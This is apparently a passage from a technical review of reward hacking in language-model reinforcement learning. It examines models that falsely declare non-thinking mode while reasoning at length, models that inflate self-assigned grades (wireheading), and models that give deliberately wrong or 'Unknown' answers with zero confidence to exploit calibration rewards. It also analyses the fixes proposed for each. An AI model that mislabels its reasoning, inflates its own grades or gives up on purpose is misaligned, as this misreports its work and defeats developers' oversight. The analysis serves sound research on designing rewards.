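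On three sets of competition problems, the verdict with the format check reached an average accuracy of 41.13%, compared with 38% for training on the true answers. The method that divides by the number of steps reached 41.19%. The best method, at 44.0%, used the verdict but reinforced only correct steps in successful solutions and discouraged only incorrect steps in failed ones. Without step penalties, this method too had led to ever longer solutions, because the judge missed errors in long texts. The reward with the 0.4 term did worst. Two of the three test sets have only 30 problems each, so a gap of three points may reflect only a few questions. Still, in two of the three attempts, counting steps helped little or not at all compared with the verdict alone. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, lists too few or overly short steps among the commonly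 reported forms of reward hacking, so these exploits are not limited to one project.

### Capping the format bonus

Format bonuses that are kept below the reward for a correct answer vary widely in size. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025), a correct answer earns 1.0, and good formatting adds 0.1 whether the answer is right or wrong. Kazakov and Javat cap the bonus at 0.75, compared with 1.0 for a correct answer. Half of the bonus is for a closing "think" tag and half is for any text after the reasoning.

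A cap on the bonus keeps wrong answers below correct ones only if there are no deductions. Kazakov and Javat also subtract 0.3 for a missing or unclosed tag, while their accuracy check ignores the tags and looks for the boxed result. With these weights, a correct answer with an unclosed tag can score 0.7, less than the 0.75 for a wrong answer in perfect format. To prevent this, the range of the format score, from the largest deduction to the largest bonus, would have to be less than 1.

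Capping the bonus to preserve the ranking doesn't prevent the amplification described earlier. In the earlier example's mixed group of eight, a bonus of 0.75 would give the well-formatted answers an average advantage of 0.60. If all eight answers were correct and half were well formatted, that bonus or any smaller one would give the well-formatted answers an advantage of 1. Kazakov and Javat's runs avoided this amplification because they did not divide by the standard deviation. In their setup, the bonus contributes ±0.375 to the advantage in either group, compared with ±0.5 for correctness in the mixed group, which is still a large share for a tag and some text after it.

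If the correctness reward is multiplied by a format check, as Rahman and colleagues did, a wrong answer never earns reward for its tags. When every answer in a group is judged correct, training still strongly discourages those that fail the check, which is appropriate when the developer needs the format.

### Paying for a label in proportion to its evidence

He, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Veri-R1*, made the reward for a label depend on support for it. Their models check factual claims. A model may search a collection of texts up to three times, and must then label the claim "support", "refute" or "not enough info" and list the passages that justify the label. The reward is

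$$R = 2\,w\,\ell + e + g$$

where $\ell$ is 1 if the label is correct and 0 otherwise, $e$ is the overlap between the cited passages and the gold evidence (the passages that the dataset lists as the proper justification), and $g$ is 1 if the output follows the format rules. The validity weight $w$ is 1 if the model cites all the gold evidence, 0.5 if it cites more than half, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a claim has three gold passages and the model correctly labels it "support" in the right format. The overlap $e$ is the number of gold passages the model cites, divided by the number of passages that are cited, gold or both.

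| Passages cited | Reward without the weight | Reward with the weight |
|---|---|---|
| One gold passage | 3.33 | 1.33 |
| Two gold passages | 3.67 | 2.67 |
| All three | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| All three and six irrelevant ones | 3.33 | 3.33 |

A model that stops after one passage loses 2.67 compared with a full check when the weight is applied, but only 0.67 without it. In training runs without the weight, the share of Qwen's responses that cited all the gold evidence fell sharply after 60 steps, then partly recovered but stayed below the share in the run with the weight. Both Qwen and Llama also gave correct labels with complete evidence more often with the weight.

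The last row of the table shows a possible new exploit, because citing everything the searches return earns a higher reward than citing two good passages. The trained model did not adopt it. On FEVER, a standard set of short claims, the original Qwen model gave the right label with all the gold evidence in 47.2% of cases, but did so without surplus citations in only 19.0%. After training, these rates rose to 55.9% and 49.1%. The overlap term, which falls with every irrelevant citation, probably accounts for much of the improvement.

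He and colleagues exempt claims whose true label is "not enough info" from the evidence requirement, since such claims often have no clear evidence to cite. This favors that label when a model is unsure. If the three labels are equally common, always guessing "not enough info" receives an average of 0.67 from the label term, while guessing "support" without evidence receives nothing. On a set of scientific claims, Qwen's accuracy on label and evidence together rose from 63.7% to 90.3% for "not enough info" but only from 2.1% to 11.4% for "support". On FEVER, it rose only from 50.3% to 55.0% for "not enough info" but from 5.0% to 45.7% for "support", so the exemption did not consistently shift the model toward "not enough info".

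## Declared reasoning modes: models that say they are not thinking

A hybrid reasoning model can answer in thinking or non-thinking mode, and its first token declares the mode for the whole answer. Training programs usually identify the mode from that token alone, so a model can declare non-thinking mode, reason at length anyway, and receive the extra reward meant for direct answers.

### Why direct answers earn more

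Long reasoning takes time and computation, and many questions don't need it. *Think Only When You Need with Large Hybrid-Reasoning Models* (2025) shows a reasoning model that was asked "Can you help me please?" and wrote three paragraphs about how to reply before offering to help. *AdaptThink* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared a 7-billion-parameter model's normal answers with the answers it gave after an empty reasoning block. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, reasoning raised accuracy only from 85.1% to 87.9%, while the average answer grew from 283 to 682 tokens. On AIME 2024, it raised accuracy from 24.2% to 53.5%, and the average answer grew from 1,929 to 10,306 tokens.

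A reward for correctness alone gives a model little reason to leave out reasoning that does no harm, so designers pay more for a correct answer without it. Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Think*, present a method called AutoThink with these basic rewards:

| Declared mode | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 1 | 0 |
| Non-thinking | 2 | −1 |

The −1 discourages guessing. If a model solves a question with probability $p$ by reasoning and $q$ without, thinking earns $p$ on average and a direct answer earns $2q - (1-q) = 3q - 1$. The direct answer earns more when $q > (1+p)/3$. Even if the model always solves the question by reasoning, answering directly earns more on average when it succeeds more than two-thirds of the time.

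AutoThink's prompt ends with the marker that opens the reasoning block, followed by an ellipsis. Even before training, a model given this prompt sometimes closes the block immediately and sometimes reasons first. AutoThink counts an answer as non-thinking if the closing marker comes first, regardless of what follows. Other methods use special tokens to mark the two modes. *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (2026) defines the chain of reasoning as empty if the model has written the non-thinking token, which assumes that the label is accurate.

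### What a false label earns

Suppose a model solves a hard question 60% of the time with reasoning and 10% of the time without.

| Course | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Declare thinking and reason | 0.6 |
| Declare non-thinking and answer directly | 2 × 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.7 |
| Declare non-thinking and reason | 2 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8 |

The false label adds 1 to the reward when the answer is correct and subtracts 1 when it is wrong. If the model succeeds with probability $p$ when it reasons, reasoning under the false label earns $3p - 1$, which exceeds the $p$ it would earn under an honest label whenever $p$ is above one half. If reasoning also improves the success rate, mislabeling earns more than an honest direct answer too. The incentive to mislabel is therefore strongest on questions the model can usually solve, but only by reasoning. On questions it usually gets wrong, the false label lowers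 the reward.

The first of AutoThink's three training stages increased the incentive to mislabel. Tu and colleagues found that under the basic rewards the model soon declared thinking every time, so in the first stage they lowered the rewards for whichever label was too common in a batch. When three-quarters of the answers declare thinking, their formula gives 0.5 for a correct thinking answer and −0.5 for a wrong one, while the non-thinking rewards stay at 2 and −1. The average reward on the hard question is then 0.1 for honest thinking and still 0.8 for mislabeling. With that mix of labels, mislabeling has the higher average reward at any success rate above one quarter.

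The mislabeled answer that Gan and colleagues print is an AutoThink model's response to the same walking-speed problem that Rahman and colleagues' model failed to solve. After the opening marker, the answer contains several turns of "Wait" and "Alternatively", closes the reasoning block a second time, and then gives the correct result. Under the basic rewards, it would earn 2 instead of 1.

### How long the "non-thinking" answers are

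Gan and colleagues measured how common such answers are in published models from three earlier methods, AutoThink, AdaptThink and Thinkless (Fang, Ma and Wang, *Thinkless*, 2025), and in their own, TNT ("Thinking-Based Non-Thinking"). All the models started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. AdaptThink adds a small bonus, $\delta$, to the reward of any answer that declares non-thinking. The figures are for AIME 2024.

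| Model | Answers declared non-thinking | Average tokens, non-thinking | Average tokens, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoThink, stage 1 | 22.8% | 10,845 | 11,976 |
| AutoThink, stage 2 | 19.0% | 7,870 | 12,777 |
| AutoThink, stage 3 | 13.3% | 4,537 | 10,655 |
| AdaptThink, δ = 0 | 11.3% | 5,468 | 10,536 |
| AdaptThink, δ = 0.02 | 42.9% | 6,549 | 11,050 |
| AdaptThink, δ = 0.05 | 44.2% | 4,076 | 11,137 |
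| Thinkless | 0% | none | 11,439 |
| TNT | 1.7% | 995 | 8,633 |

After AutoThink's first stage, answers declared non-thinking were about 90% as long as the others. A model that chose its mode well would declare non-thinking mostly on easier problems, so the gap should have been wider even if those answers contained some hidden reasoning. The third stage rewards correct answers less when they are longer than other correct answers to the same question, which probably explains much of the later fall in length.

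The low figures for Thinkless and TNT are weak evidence about mislabeling on this test, because Thinkless never declared non-thinking and the TNT average comes from very few answers to only 30 problems. A set of Olympiad problems gives a better comparison. On that set, TNT declared non-thinking for 20.7% of its answers, which averaged 937 tokens, against 6,086 for its thinking answers. AutoThink's first stage declared non-thinking for 37.3% of its answers, which averaged 3,806 tokens, against 10,033 for its thinking answers.

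### Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning

Of the three repairs, only the one in Thinkless still lets a model earn more by mislabeling its reasoning. A correct short answer earns 1, a correct thinking answer earns $1-\gamma$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and any wrong answer earns −1. If $\gamma = 0.5$ and reasoning solves the hard question 60% of the time, reasoning earns an average of −0.1 under the "thinking" label and 0.2 under the "short" label. The false label earns more at every success rate above zero, because a correct answer earns more under it and a wrong answer earns −1 under either label.

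Before reinforcement learning begins, Thinkless goes through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers. For each question, Fang and colleagues paired a long answer from DeepSeek-R1 with a short one from a small mathematics model, and put the matching token in front of each. Because of this training, the model rarely writes a long chain of reasoning after the "short" token, so reinforcement learning has few such answers to reward. In Gan and colleagues' tests on three sets of problems, Thinkless's non-thinking answers averaged between 367 and 467 tokens.

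According to Gan and colleagues, the fine-tuning set has about 2 million examples, roughly 50 times the 40,000 problems used for reinforcement learning. A model with 671 billion parameters had to write its long answers. Gan and colleagues also object that fine-tuning reduced accuracy on AIME 2024 to about 10%. That is close only to the short mode's accuracy, which Fang and colleagues measured at 8%. In thinking mode they measured 30.7%, slightly above the original model's 28%.

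Thinkless also had a problem unrelated to false labels. Under ordinary GRPO, the model nearly stopped choosing thinking mode within 120 updates. That version of GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its length, so the mode token has about a twentieth as much influence in a 10,000-token answer as in a 500-token one. Fang and colleagues fixed this by giving the mode token its own constant weight.

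Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *AdaThinking-E*, saw the same collapse in a model that answers questions about documents, and they gave the mode token its own reward. Early in training this reward favors uncertainty between the modes. Later it favors a firm choice, with more weight on the mode that gives more correct answers to the question. The rest of the answer is rewarded only for correctness, regardless of the label. Separating the rewards prevents collapse, but the label can still be false, because reasoning after the non-thinking token can make that mode more accurate and so raise the mode token's reward.

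### One token cap for every question

Zhang and colleagues derived AdaptThink's bonus by maximizing non-thinking answers under the constraint that accuracy doesn't fall. The parameter $\delta$ sets how much accuracy training will give up for more of these answers. It is 0.05 by default, and the method doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the bonus stays small. On the hard question, honest thinking gets a reward of 0.6, an honest direct answer gets 0.15, and reasoning under the non-thinking label gets 0.65. Mislabeling adds only 0.05 to the reward for honest thinking, but it does so at every success rate.

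Gan and colleagues report that AdaptThink tries to prevent this by capping non-thinking answers at fewer tokens than thinking ones. A cap needs no extra training data, and a program can enforce it exactly. If the software kept the cap after training, a model that declared non-thinking would have to answer briefly.

Gan and colleagues argue that no single length cap suits all questions. A low cap rules out direct solutions to hard problems, which may need many lines of algebra, while a cap high enough for those lets a model reason freely about easy ones. In one of their examples, a model answers a simple continued fraction problem with 1,342 tokens of reasoning and a 479-token solution. A 2,000-token cap would count the whole response as non-thinking.

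Their own examples suggest a smaller problem, however. In their printed answer to a hard counting problem, the reasoning takes 11,156 tokens and the solution only 671. A cap of 1,000 tokens would have separated reasoning from solution in both examples. AdaptThink's non-thinking answers on AIME 2024 averaged 4,076 tokens even with the default bonus, so its cap was probably much looser than that, which may have mattered as much as the cap's uniformity.

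### A cap for each question

TNT sets the cap from the model's own thinking answers. In these, the text after the closing marker is a clean solution with the exploration left out, which is roughly what an honest non-thinking answer should look like. For a question $x$, let $T_x$ be the set of sampled answers that declare thinking, and let $h(y)$ be the number of tokens after the closing marker in answer $y$. The cap is

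$$L_x = \omega \cdot \frac{1}{|T_x|} \sum_{y \in T_x} h(y)$$

Gan and colleagues set $\omega$ to 2 so that a direct answer slightly longer than average isn't penalized. If no sampled answer declares thinking, the cap is 1,000 tokens. A thinking answer still earns 1 if right and 0 if wrong. A non-thinking answer within the cap earns 2 if right and −1 if wrong, and one over the cap earns −2 either way.

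Suppose the solutions to the hard question average 500 tokens, which makes the cap 1,000.

| Course | Without the cap | With the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Declare thinking and reason | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Declare non-thinking and answer directly | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Declare non-thinking and reason for several thousand tokens | 0.8 | −2 |

Honest thinking is now the best course. A long mislabeled answer earns −2 even when it is correct. A model could still falsely claim not to be thinking and fit a little reasoning under the cap. If 900 tokens of reasoning solved the question 58% of the time, the false label would earn 0.74 on average. That would hardly matter to a developer who wants to save computation, because the answer would be short.

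The model writes the solutions that determine the cap, so it could in principle raise the cap by writing longer ones. GRPO does little to reinforce this, because a longer solution doesn't increase the reward of the thinking answer that contains it, and a higher cap can only help the non-thinking answers in the same group.

The cap takes almost no computation to calculate, because training has already sampled the answers. But it penalizes long answers that really are direct solutions, since a correct answer over the cap earns less than a wrong one under it. This may be one reason why TNT declares non-thinking less often than AutoThink does (20.7% of answers to the Olympiad problems, compared with 46.8% after AutoThink's third stage). TNT still used slightly fewer tokens overall, averaging 5,893 tokens and 41.0% accuracy across five sets of problems, against 6,352 tokens and 40.0% for AutoThink.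 The original model averaged 12,736 tokens and 37.0% accuracy.

### Length and "Wait" as signs of reasoning

To test the cap, Gan and colleagues also trained a model with AutoThink's basic rewards and no cap. They counted how many non-thinking answers on three problem sets contained words typical of long reasoning, such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Double-Check".

| Training step | Without the cap | With the cap |
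|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.9% | 0% |
| 300 | 17.9% | 7.2% |
| 500 | 94.2% | 5.1% |

This is good evidence that the cap changed what the model learned, because the words had no part in the reward. Tarek and Beheshti, by contrast, counted the same phrases they penalized. The slow start also makes sense, because a closing marker followed by long reasoning was probably rare at first.

But the words are only a surface sign, and longer texts have more chances to contain them. If a model wrote such a word at random, once every 2,000 tokens on average, about 33% of its 800-token answers and 98% of its 8,000-token answers would contain at least one. Length alone may therefore explain part of the difference at step 500.

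Some of these words also appear in direct answers that contain no hidden reasoning. Zhang and colleagues found them in 8.2% of the answers that their 1.5-billion-parameter model gave with an empty reasoning block before training. After AdaptThink training the figure was 7.9%, so by this measure training had not added any hidden reasoning. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it rose from 0.9% to 4.2%. Gan and colleagues found the words much more often in AdaptThink's answers than in TNT's, but they used harder problems than Zhang and colleagues did. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving no reward to non-thinking answers that contain hidden reasoning. If a program identified such answers by these words, the model could still earn the reward by reasoning without them.

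Length is also a weak sign of reasoning, because a direct solution to a hard problem can be long. Zhang and colleagues gave the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model an empty reasoning block, and it averaged 2,190 tokens on AIME 2024. Tu and colleagues suppressed reasoning with a different prompt and allowed longer answers, and it averaged 5,793. Compared with that second figure, the 4,537 tokens of AutoThink's third stage are not suspicious, but the 10,845 of its first stage still are. Token count is still an exact measure of how much output the model has to generate.

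Tu and colleagues tested more directly whether the label affects the answer, by forcing the mode through the prompt. Before training, a prompt that suppressed reasoning reduced the average answer on five sets of problems from 10,633 to 2,528 tokens, and accuracy from 48.6% to 37.5%. After AutoThink's third stage, forcing non-thinking mode reduced the average only from 5,408 to 4,722 tokens, and accuracy from 52.1% to 50.9%. The two prompts were not identical, and training may also have made the model better at answering directly. Still, the declared mode had lost most of its influence on how much the model wrote. Tu and colleagues list reasoning after the closing marker as a limitation and call it reward hacking.

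### Reasoning that leaks into non-thinking mode

A model can reason in non-thinking mode even if no reward favors that label. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang et al., 2025) tested Qwen3, a family of hybrid models in which the user chooses the mode with a control token in the prompt. With thinking switched off, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 4,062 tokens on AIME 2024 and solved 24% of the problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model of similar size without a thinking mode, averaged 1,729 tokens and solved 6.7%. Qwen3's answers contained 184 words such as "wait" and "hmm", while the other model's contained none.

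They also asked a judge model whether Qwen3's non-thinking answers contained reasoning, and it found some in 92% to 100% of them, depending on the model and the test. These figures overstate the problem, because the judge counted any visible chain of reasoning and the prompt they print tells the model to reason step by step. In one test the judge found reasoning in 98% of the answers, although all the answers together contained only 24 of the telltale words, so much of what it found was probably the ordinary steps of working out an answer.

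Stronger evidence comes from models the researchers trained using only supervised fine-tuning. One model learned from a mixture of thinking and non-thinking examples, and another from non-thinking examples alone. On MATH500, a set of competition problems for high-school students, the mixed model averaged 2,971 tokens in non-thinking mode and used the telltale words 64,622 times. The other model averaged 430 tokens and never used them. Supervised fine-tuning has no reward to exploit, so the habit must have spread from the thinking examples. It spread unevenly. On AIME 2024, the mixed model averaged only 854 tokens in non-thinking mode and used one such word.

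Training on thinking examples first, then on a larger mixture, reduced this leakage. Compared with an earlier mixed run, average length on MATH500 fell from 1,086 to 586 tokens and the count of telltale words fell from 5,917 to 522, with no loss of accuracy. On science and mathematics questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the count of telltale words fell from 24,653 to 4,017, but accuracy in non-thinking mode also fell, from 81.0% to 60.6%, apparently because the leaked reasoning had been helping the model find the answers.

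A mismatch between mode and behavior alone therefore doesn't show that a model learned to mislabel for reward. Gan and colleagues' two runs don't settle whether it did, because both gave extra reward for non-thinking answers and differed only in the cap. Isolating the effect of the extra reward would take a comparison like Africa and Ting's, with one run that gives no reward for the label.

AdaptThink with $\delta = 0$ comes close to such a run, yet its non-thinking answers on AIME 2024 averaged 5,468 tokens, more than with the default bonus. This may be because the training software forces half of all sampled answers to begin with the closing marker and rewards the correct ones. The model can therefore learn to reason after the marker, since reasoning produces more correct answers. But the average may rest on few answers. Gan and colleagues found that this model declared non-thinking 11.3%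 of the time on AIME 2024, while Zhang and colleagues had measured only 0.2%.

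## Self-assigned grades and stated confidence

A reward depends most directly on a declared label when the model grades its own answer and that grade is the whole reward. Raising the grade then raises the reward by the same amount, regardless of the answer. Africa and Ting analyzed this case mathematically before running the experiment mentioned earlier.

### When the grade is the reward

Their lemma concerns an agent that acts repeatedly and receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each action. The reward depends on an observation, such as a measurement or a grade, and not on the true state of affairs. The lemma makes three assumptions:

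- One action, the wireheading action, always yields the maximum reward of 1.
- Actions that influence the observation only by doing the task yield at most $r_{\text{task}}$ on average, which is less than 1.
- The wireheading action is available in every situation.

If rewards are discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step, with $0 \le \gamma < 1$, an agent that always wireheads collects $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, the maximum possible. An agent that takes one honest action and then maximizes its reward collects at most $r_{\text{task}} + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The difference is at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$, which is positive, so wireheading is the better choice in every situation for any such $\gamma$.

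For a model that grades itself, each action is an answer together with a grade, and wireheading means giving a grade of 1. The lemma therefore predicts inflated grades, but not how good the answers will be. A good summary and a line of nonsense receive the same reward if both are graded 1, so the model has no incentive to do the task well or badly. The lemma describes the best policy, which training may not find.

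Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B under three conditions on each of three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing news articles in one sentence. A program scored the summaries by their word overlap with a reference summary.

| Condition | Model grades itself | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | no | external score |
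| Honest | yes | external score |
| Selfgrade | yes | the model's own grade |

On summaries, the reward in the Selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95 while accuracy was about 0.05. Accuracy in the control condition was about 0.20. The gaps given earlier between average grade and accuracy were 0.92 for the Selfgrade condition and 0.55 for the Honest condition.

Both conditions use the same prompts and the same two steps, so the difference between the gaps comes from the reward. But from Honest to Selfgrade, the reward both starts to favor high grades and stops favoring good summaries. If accuracy in the Honest condition was also about 0.20, the average grade rose from about 0.75 to 0.97 and accuracy fell by 0.15. About two-fifths of the extra inflation would then come from worse summaries.

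Grade inflation was smaller on tasks with clear right answers. It was about 0.20 on film reviews in the Selfgrade condition, and near zero or negative on both reviews and arithmetic in the Honest condition. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got 75% of the answers right. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat grades and correct answers as separate sources of reward. But correct answers earned nothing in this condition, so a simpler explanation is that nothing pushed accuracy down.

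The study is small, with 500 rounds of training per run and 100 examples per task. Africa and Ting also caution that removing the grade from the reward may not stop more capable models from inflating their grades for other reasons, such as influencing whether developers deploy them.

### Scoring confidence against the outcome

A self-assigned number can be useful if the reward depends on how well it matches what happened. Suppose a model states a probability $q$ that its answer is correct, and a checker then finds the answer correct ($a = 1$) or wrong ($a = 0$). The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the squared error $(q-a)^2$. Used as a reward, it gets a minus sign. If the answer is correct with probability $p$, the expected reward is

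$$-\big[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\big] = -(q-p)^2 - p(1-p)$$

Only the first term on the right depends on $q$, and it is largest when $q = p$. Stating the true probability therefore maximizes the expected score, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. A model with a 60% chance of being right scores −0.24 on average if it states 0.6, and −0.40 if it states 1.

The second term, $-p(1-p)$, creates a new exploit. It is zero when the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong, and a model can always give an answer that is certain to be wrong. If it answers an arithmetic problem with "banana" and states a confidence of 0, it earns 0, which is better than the −0.24 for an honest attempt.

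This is almost the reverse of relabeling. The stated confidence is perfectly accurate, and training has changed the behavior to make an accurate label easy to give. (Calling the error deliberate only means that the policy favors an answer sure to count as wrong.)

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) observed this collapse in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to 63% accuracy on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two passages, then continued training with the Brier score as the only reward. The model ended up giving empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. Its accuracy was also zero, so it was perfectly calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities matched its actual rate of correct answers.

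In another run, the same reward applied only to the text after the answer, where the model discusses its uncertainty and states its confidence. Accuracy stayed at 62.0% because the reward no longer acted on the answer. Methods that have a model report on its own conduct and score that report only for honesty rely on a similar separation.

### Adding a reward for correctness

Damani and colleagues' main method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), trains the answer and the confidence together. It adds 1 point for a correct answer:

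$$R = a - (q-a)^2$$

The expected reward is now $p^2 - (q-p)^2$. Honesty ($q = p$) is still best and earns $p^2$, which increases with the model's chance of being right. With a 60% chance, an honest attempt earns 0.36, while a deliberate error still earns 0.

The repair depends on the weight of the Brier term. If that weight is $k$, an honest model earns $p - k\,p(1-p)$.

| Chance of being right | Brier score alone | Correctness plus Brier, k = 1 | Correctness plus Brier, k = 2 |
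|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.16 | 0.04 | −0.12 |
| 40% | −0.24 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| 60% | −0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| 80% | −0.16 | 0.64 | 0.48 |

A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence always earns 0. When the weight on calibration, $k$, is above 1, this beats an honest attempt whenever the chance of being right is below $1 - 1/k$, which is one half for $k = 2$. A developer who doubles the weight to get more honest confidence would therefore reward the model for giving up on hard questions.

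Other proper scoring rules need a different correction, and some can't be corrected this way. Damani and colleagues prove that, at every stated confidence $q$, the reward for correctness must be at least as large as the penalty for a right answer minus the penalty for a wrong one. For the Brier score this difference is $(1-q)^2 - q^2 = 1 - 2q$, which is never more than 1. The logarithmic score penalizes a right answer by $-\ln q$ and a wrong one by $-\ln(1-q)$, so the difference grows without limit as $q$ approaches 0, and no fixed reward for correctness is large enough.

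*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the RLCR reward from users' tolerance for wrong answers. Suppose each user has a threshold $t$ and wants to see an answer only if its chance of being right is at least $t$. The model states a confidence $q$, and the software withholds the answer when $q < t$. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and withholding the answer earns $2t - 1$, which is close to the reward for a correct answer when the user is very cautious. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the reward is $2qa - q^2$, where $a$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. This is the RLCR reward written differently. Overstating confidence lowers the expected reward because some users then see answers that are less likely to be right than they require. Wu and colleagues had first tried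 putting $t$ in the prompt and letting the model decide whether to answer, but how often the trained model refused barely changed with $t$.

A drawback of a $p^2$ reward is that it gives little credit for progress on hard questions. Raising the chance of success from 10% to 20% adds 0.03 to the expected reward, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. Either improvement would add 0.10 if only correctness counted.

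### How well RLCR worked

Damani and colleagues compared RLCR with training for correctness alone. To measure expected calibration error, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gaps between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

| Training and test | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy, RLCR | Calibration error, correctness only | Calibration error, RLCR |
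|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Trained on HotpotQA, tested on six other datasets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Trained and tested on mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Trained on mathematics, tested on five other datasets | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |

Calibration improved greatly with almost no loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar datasets, however, the stated confidence was still off by more than 0.2 on average. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted one another.

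A low calibration error alone does not show that a model's stated confidence helps tell its correct answers from its wrong ones. A model that answered 62% of HotpotQA questions correctly and always stated a confidence of 0.62 would have an error near zero. Damani and colleagues therefore also measured how often a correct answer had a higher confidence than a wrong one. The rate was 69% for RLCR and 50%, the same as chance, for the model trained only for correctness.

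RLCR's reward accounts for most of the improvement in calibration, although its prompt also asks the model to analyze its uncertainty before stating a confidence. Without that analysis, RLCR's calibration error on HotpotQA was still only 0.09, while the model trained only for correctness had an error of 0.34 even with the same analysis prompt.

Confidence can also come from a source other than the model's own text. Damani and colleagues trained a second 7-billion-parameter model to predict whether the first model's answers were correct. Its calibration error was 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other datasets, which is nearly as good as RLCR, but this method requires running two large models. Wu and colleagues used the value network that PPO already trains. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, the smoothed calibration error was 0.06 for the value network's estimates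 and 0.18 for the confidence stated by a 4-billion-parameter model trained with the RLCR reward.

The order reversed on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, where both methods did poorly, with errors of 0.67 for the value network and 0.46 for stated confidence. The model that stated its confidence was right only 6% of the time, so an error of 0.46 suggests that its stated confidence averaged roughly 50%.

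### Conditions for a non-hackable reward

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out which rewards of this kind are safe. Let $f(c)$ be the reward for a correct answer with stated confidence $c$, and $g(c)$ the reward for a wrong one. They call the pair non-hackable if it has three properties:

- Interpretability: $f$ rises with $c$ and $g$ falls, so confidence helps when the answer is right and hurts when it is wrong.
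- Proper scoring: a model that is right with probability $p$ gets the highest expected reward by stating $p$.
- Best effort: the expected reward of an honest model, $c f(c) + (1-c) g(c)$, rises with $c$, so it always pays to be more likely to be right.

In the weak version, the quantities that should rise need only never fall, and stating $p$ needs only to be among the best choices. Tan and colleagues prove that a pair with continuous derivatives is weakly non-hackable over the whole range of confidence exactly when some function $h$ satisfies

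$$h(c) = \frac{f'(c)}{c-1} = \frac{g'(c)}{c}, \qquad h(c) \le 0, \qquad f(0^+) \ge g(0^+)$$

where $0^+$ means the limit as confidence approaches zero. If $h$ is below zero everywhere, the pair is strictly non-hackable.

The equation for $h$ requires that if a small increase in confidence raises the reward for a correct answer, it must lower the reward for a wrong one by $c/(1-c)$ times as much. At a confidence of 0.8, the loss must be four times the gain. The condition $h \le 0$ ensures that higher confidence never lowers the reward for a correct answer or raises the reward for a wrong one. The last condition requires a correct answer to earn at least as much as a wrong one when confidence is near zero. Checking this near zero is enough because an honest model's expected reward rises at the rate $f(c) - g(c)$, and the other conditions prevent that gap from shrinking as $c$ grows.

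When the reward is correctness plus a Brier term of weight $k$, $h$ equals $-2k$, which is negative as required. At zero confidence, a correct answer receives $1-k$ and a wrong one receives 0, so the reward is non-hackable only if $k$ is at most 1. With $k = 2$, a model that states zero confidence receives $-1$ for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one is weakly non-hackable. A wrong answer never gets a higher reward than a correct one, but the reward does not depend on the model's stated confidence, so the model has no incentive to report that confidence honestly.

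### Giving up on the hard questions

Tan and colleagues tested these predictions by training a 3-billion-parameter model with different rewards. Like Damani and colleagues, they left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The division biases stated confidence because honesty maximizes the average reward, and dividing makes some groups count more than others in that average.

One dataset was a version of HotpotQA with passages removed at random. Easy questions kept both of the passages needed for the answer, medium ones kept one, and hard ones kept neither, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in training. The table shows accuracy after training.

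| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness plus Brier, k = 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness plus Brier, k = 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Compared with training for correctness alone, training with $k = 2$ reduced accuracy by about a sixth on the easy questions and by more than half on the hard ones. This would be expected if the model had learned to give up on questions it was likely to get wrong. By the end of training, some responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Tan and colleagues note that such selective errors can go unnoticed if overall accuracy is still rising.

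The results on mathematics fit the theory less well. On DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult problems, accuracy with $k = 2$ was below 0.1% at every level of difficulty, while training for correctness alone reached 39% to 53%. On BigMath, an easier set, $k = 2$ had almost no effect. On the hardest third of its problems, accuracy was 31.9%, compared with 32.3% for correctness alone, even though giving up would have earned more reward on most problems with such a low chance of success.

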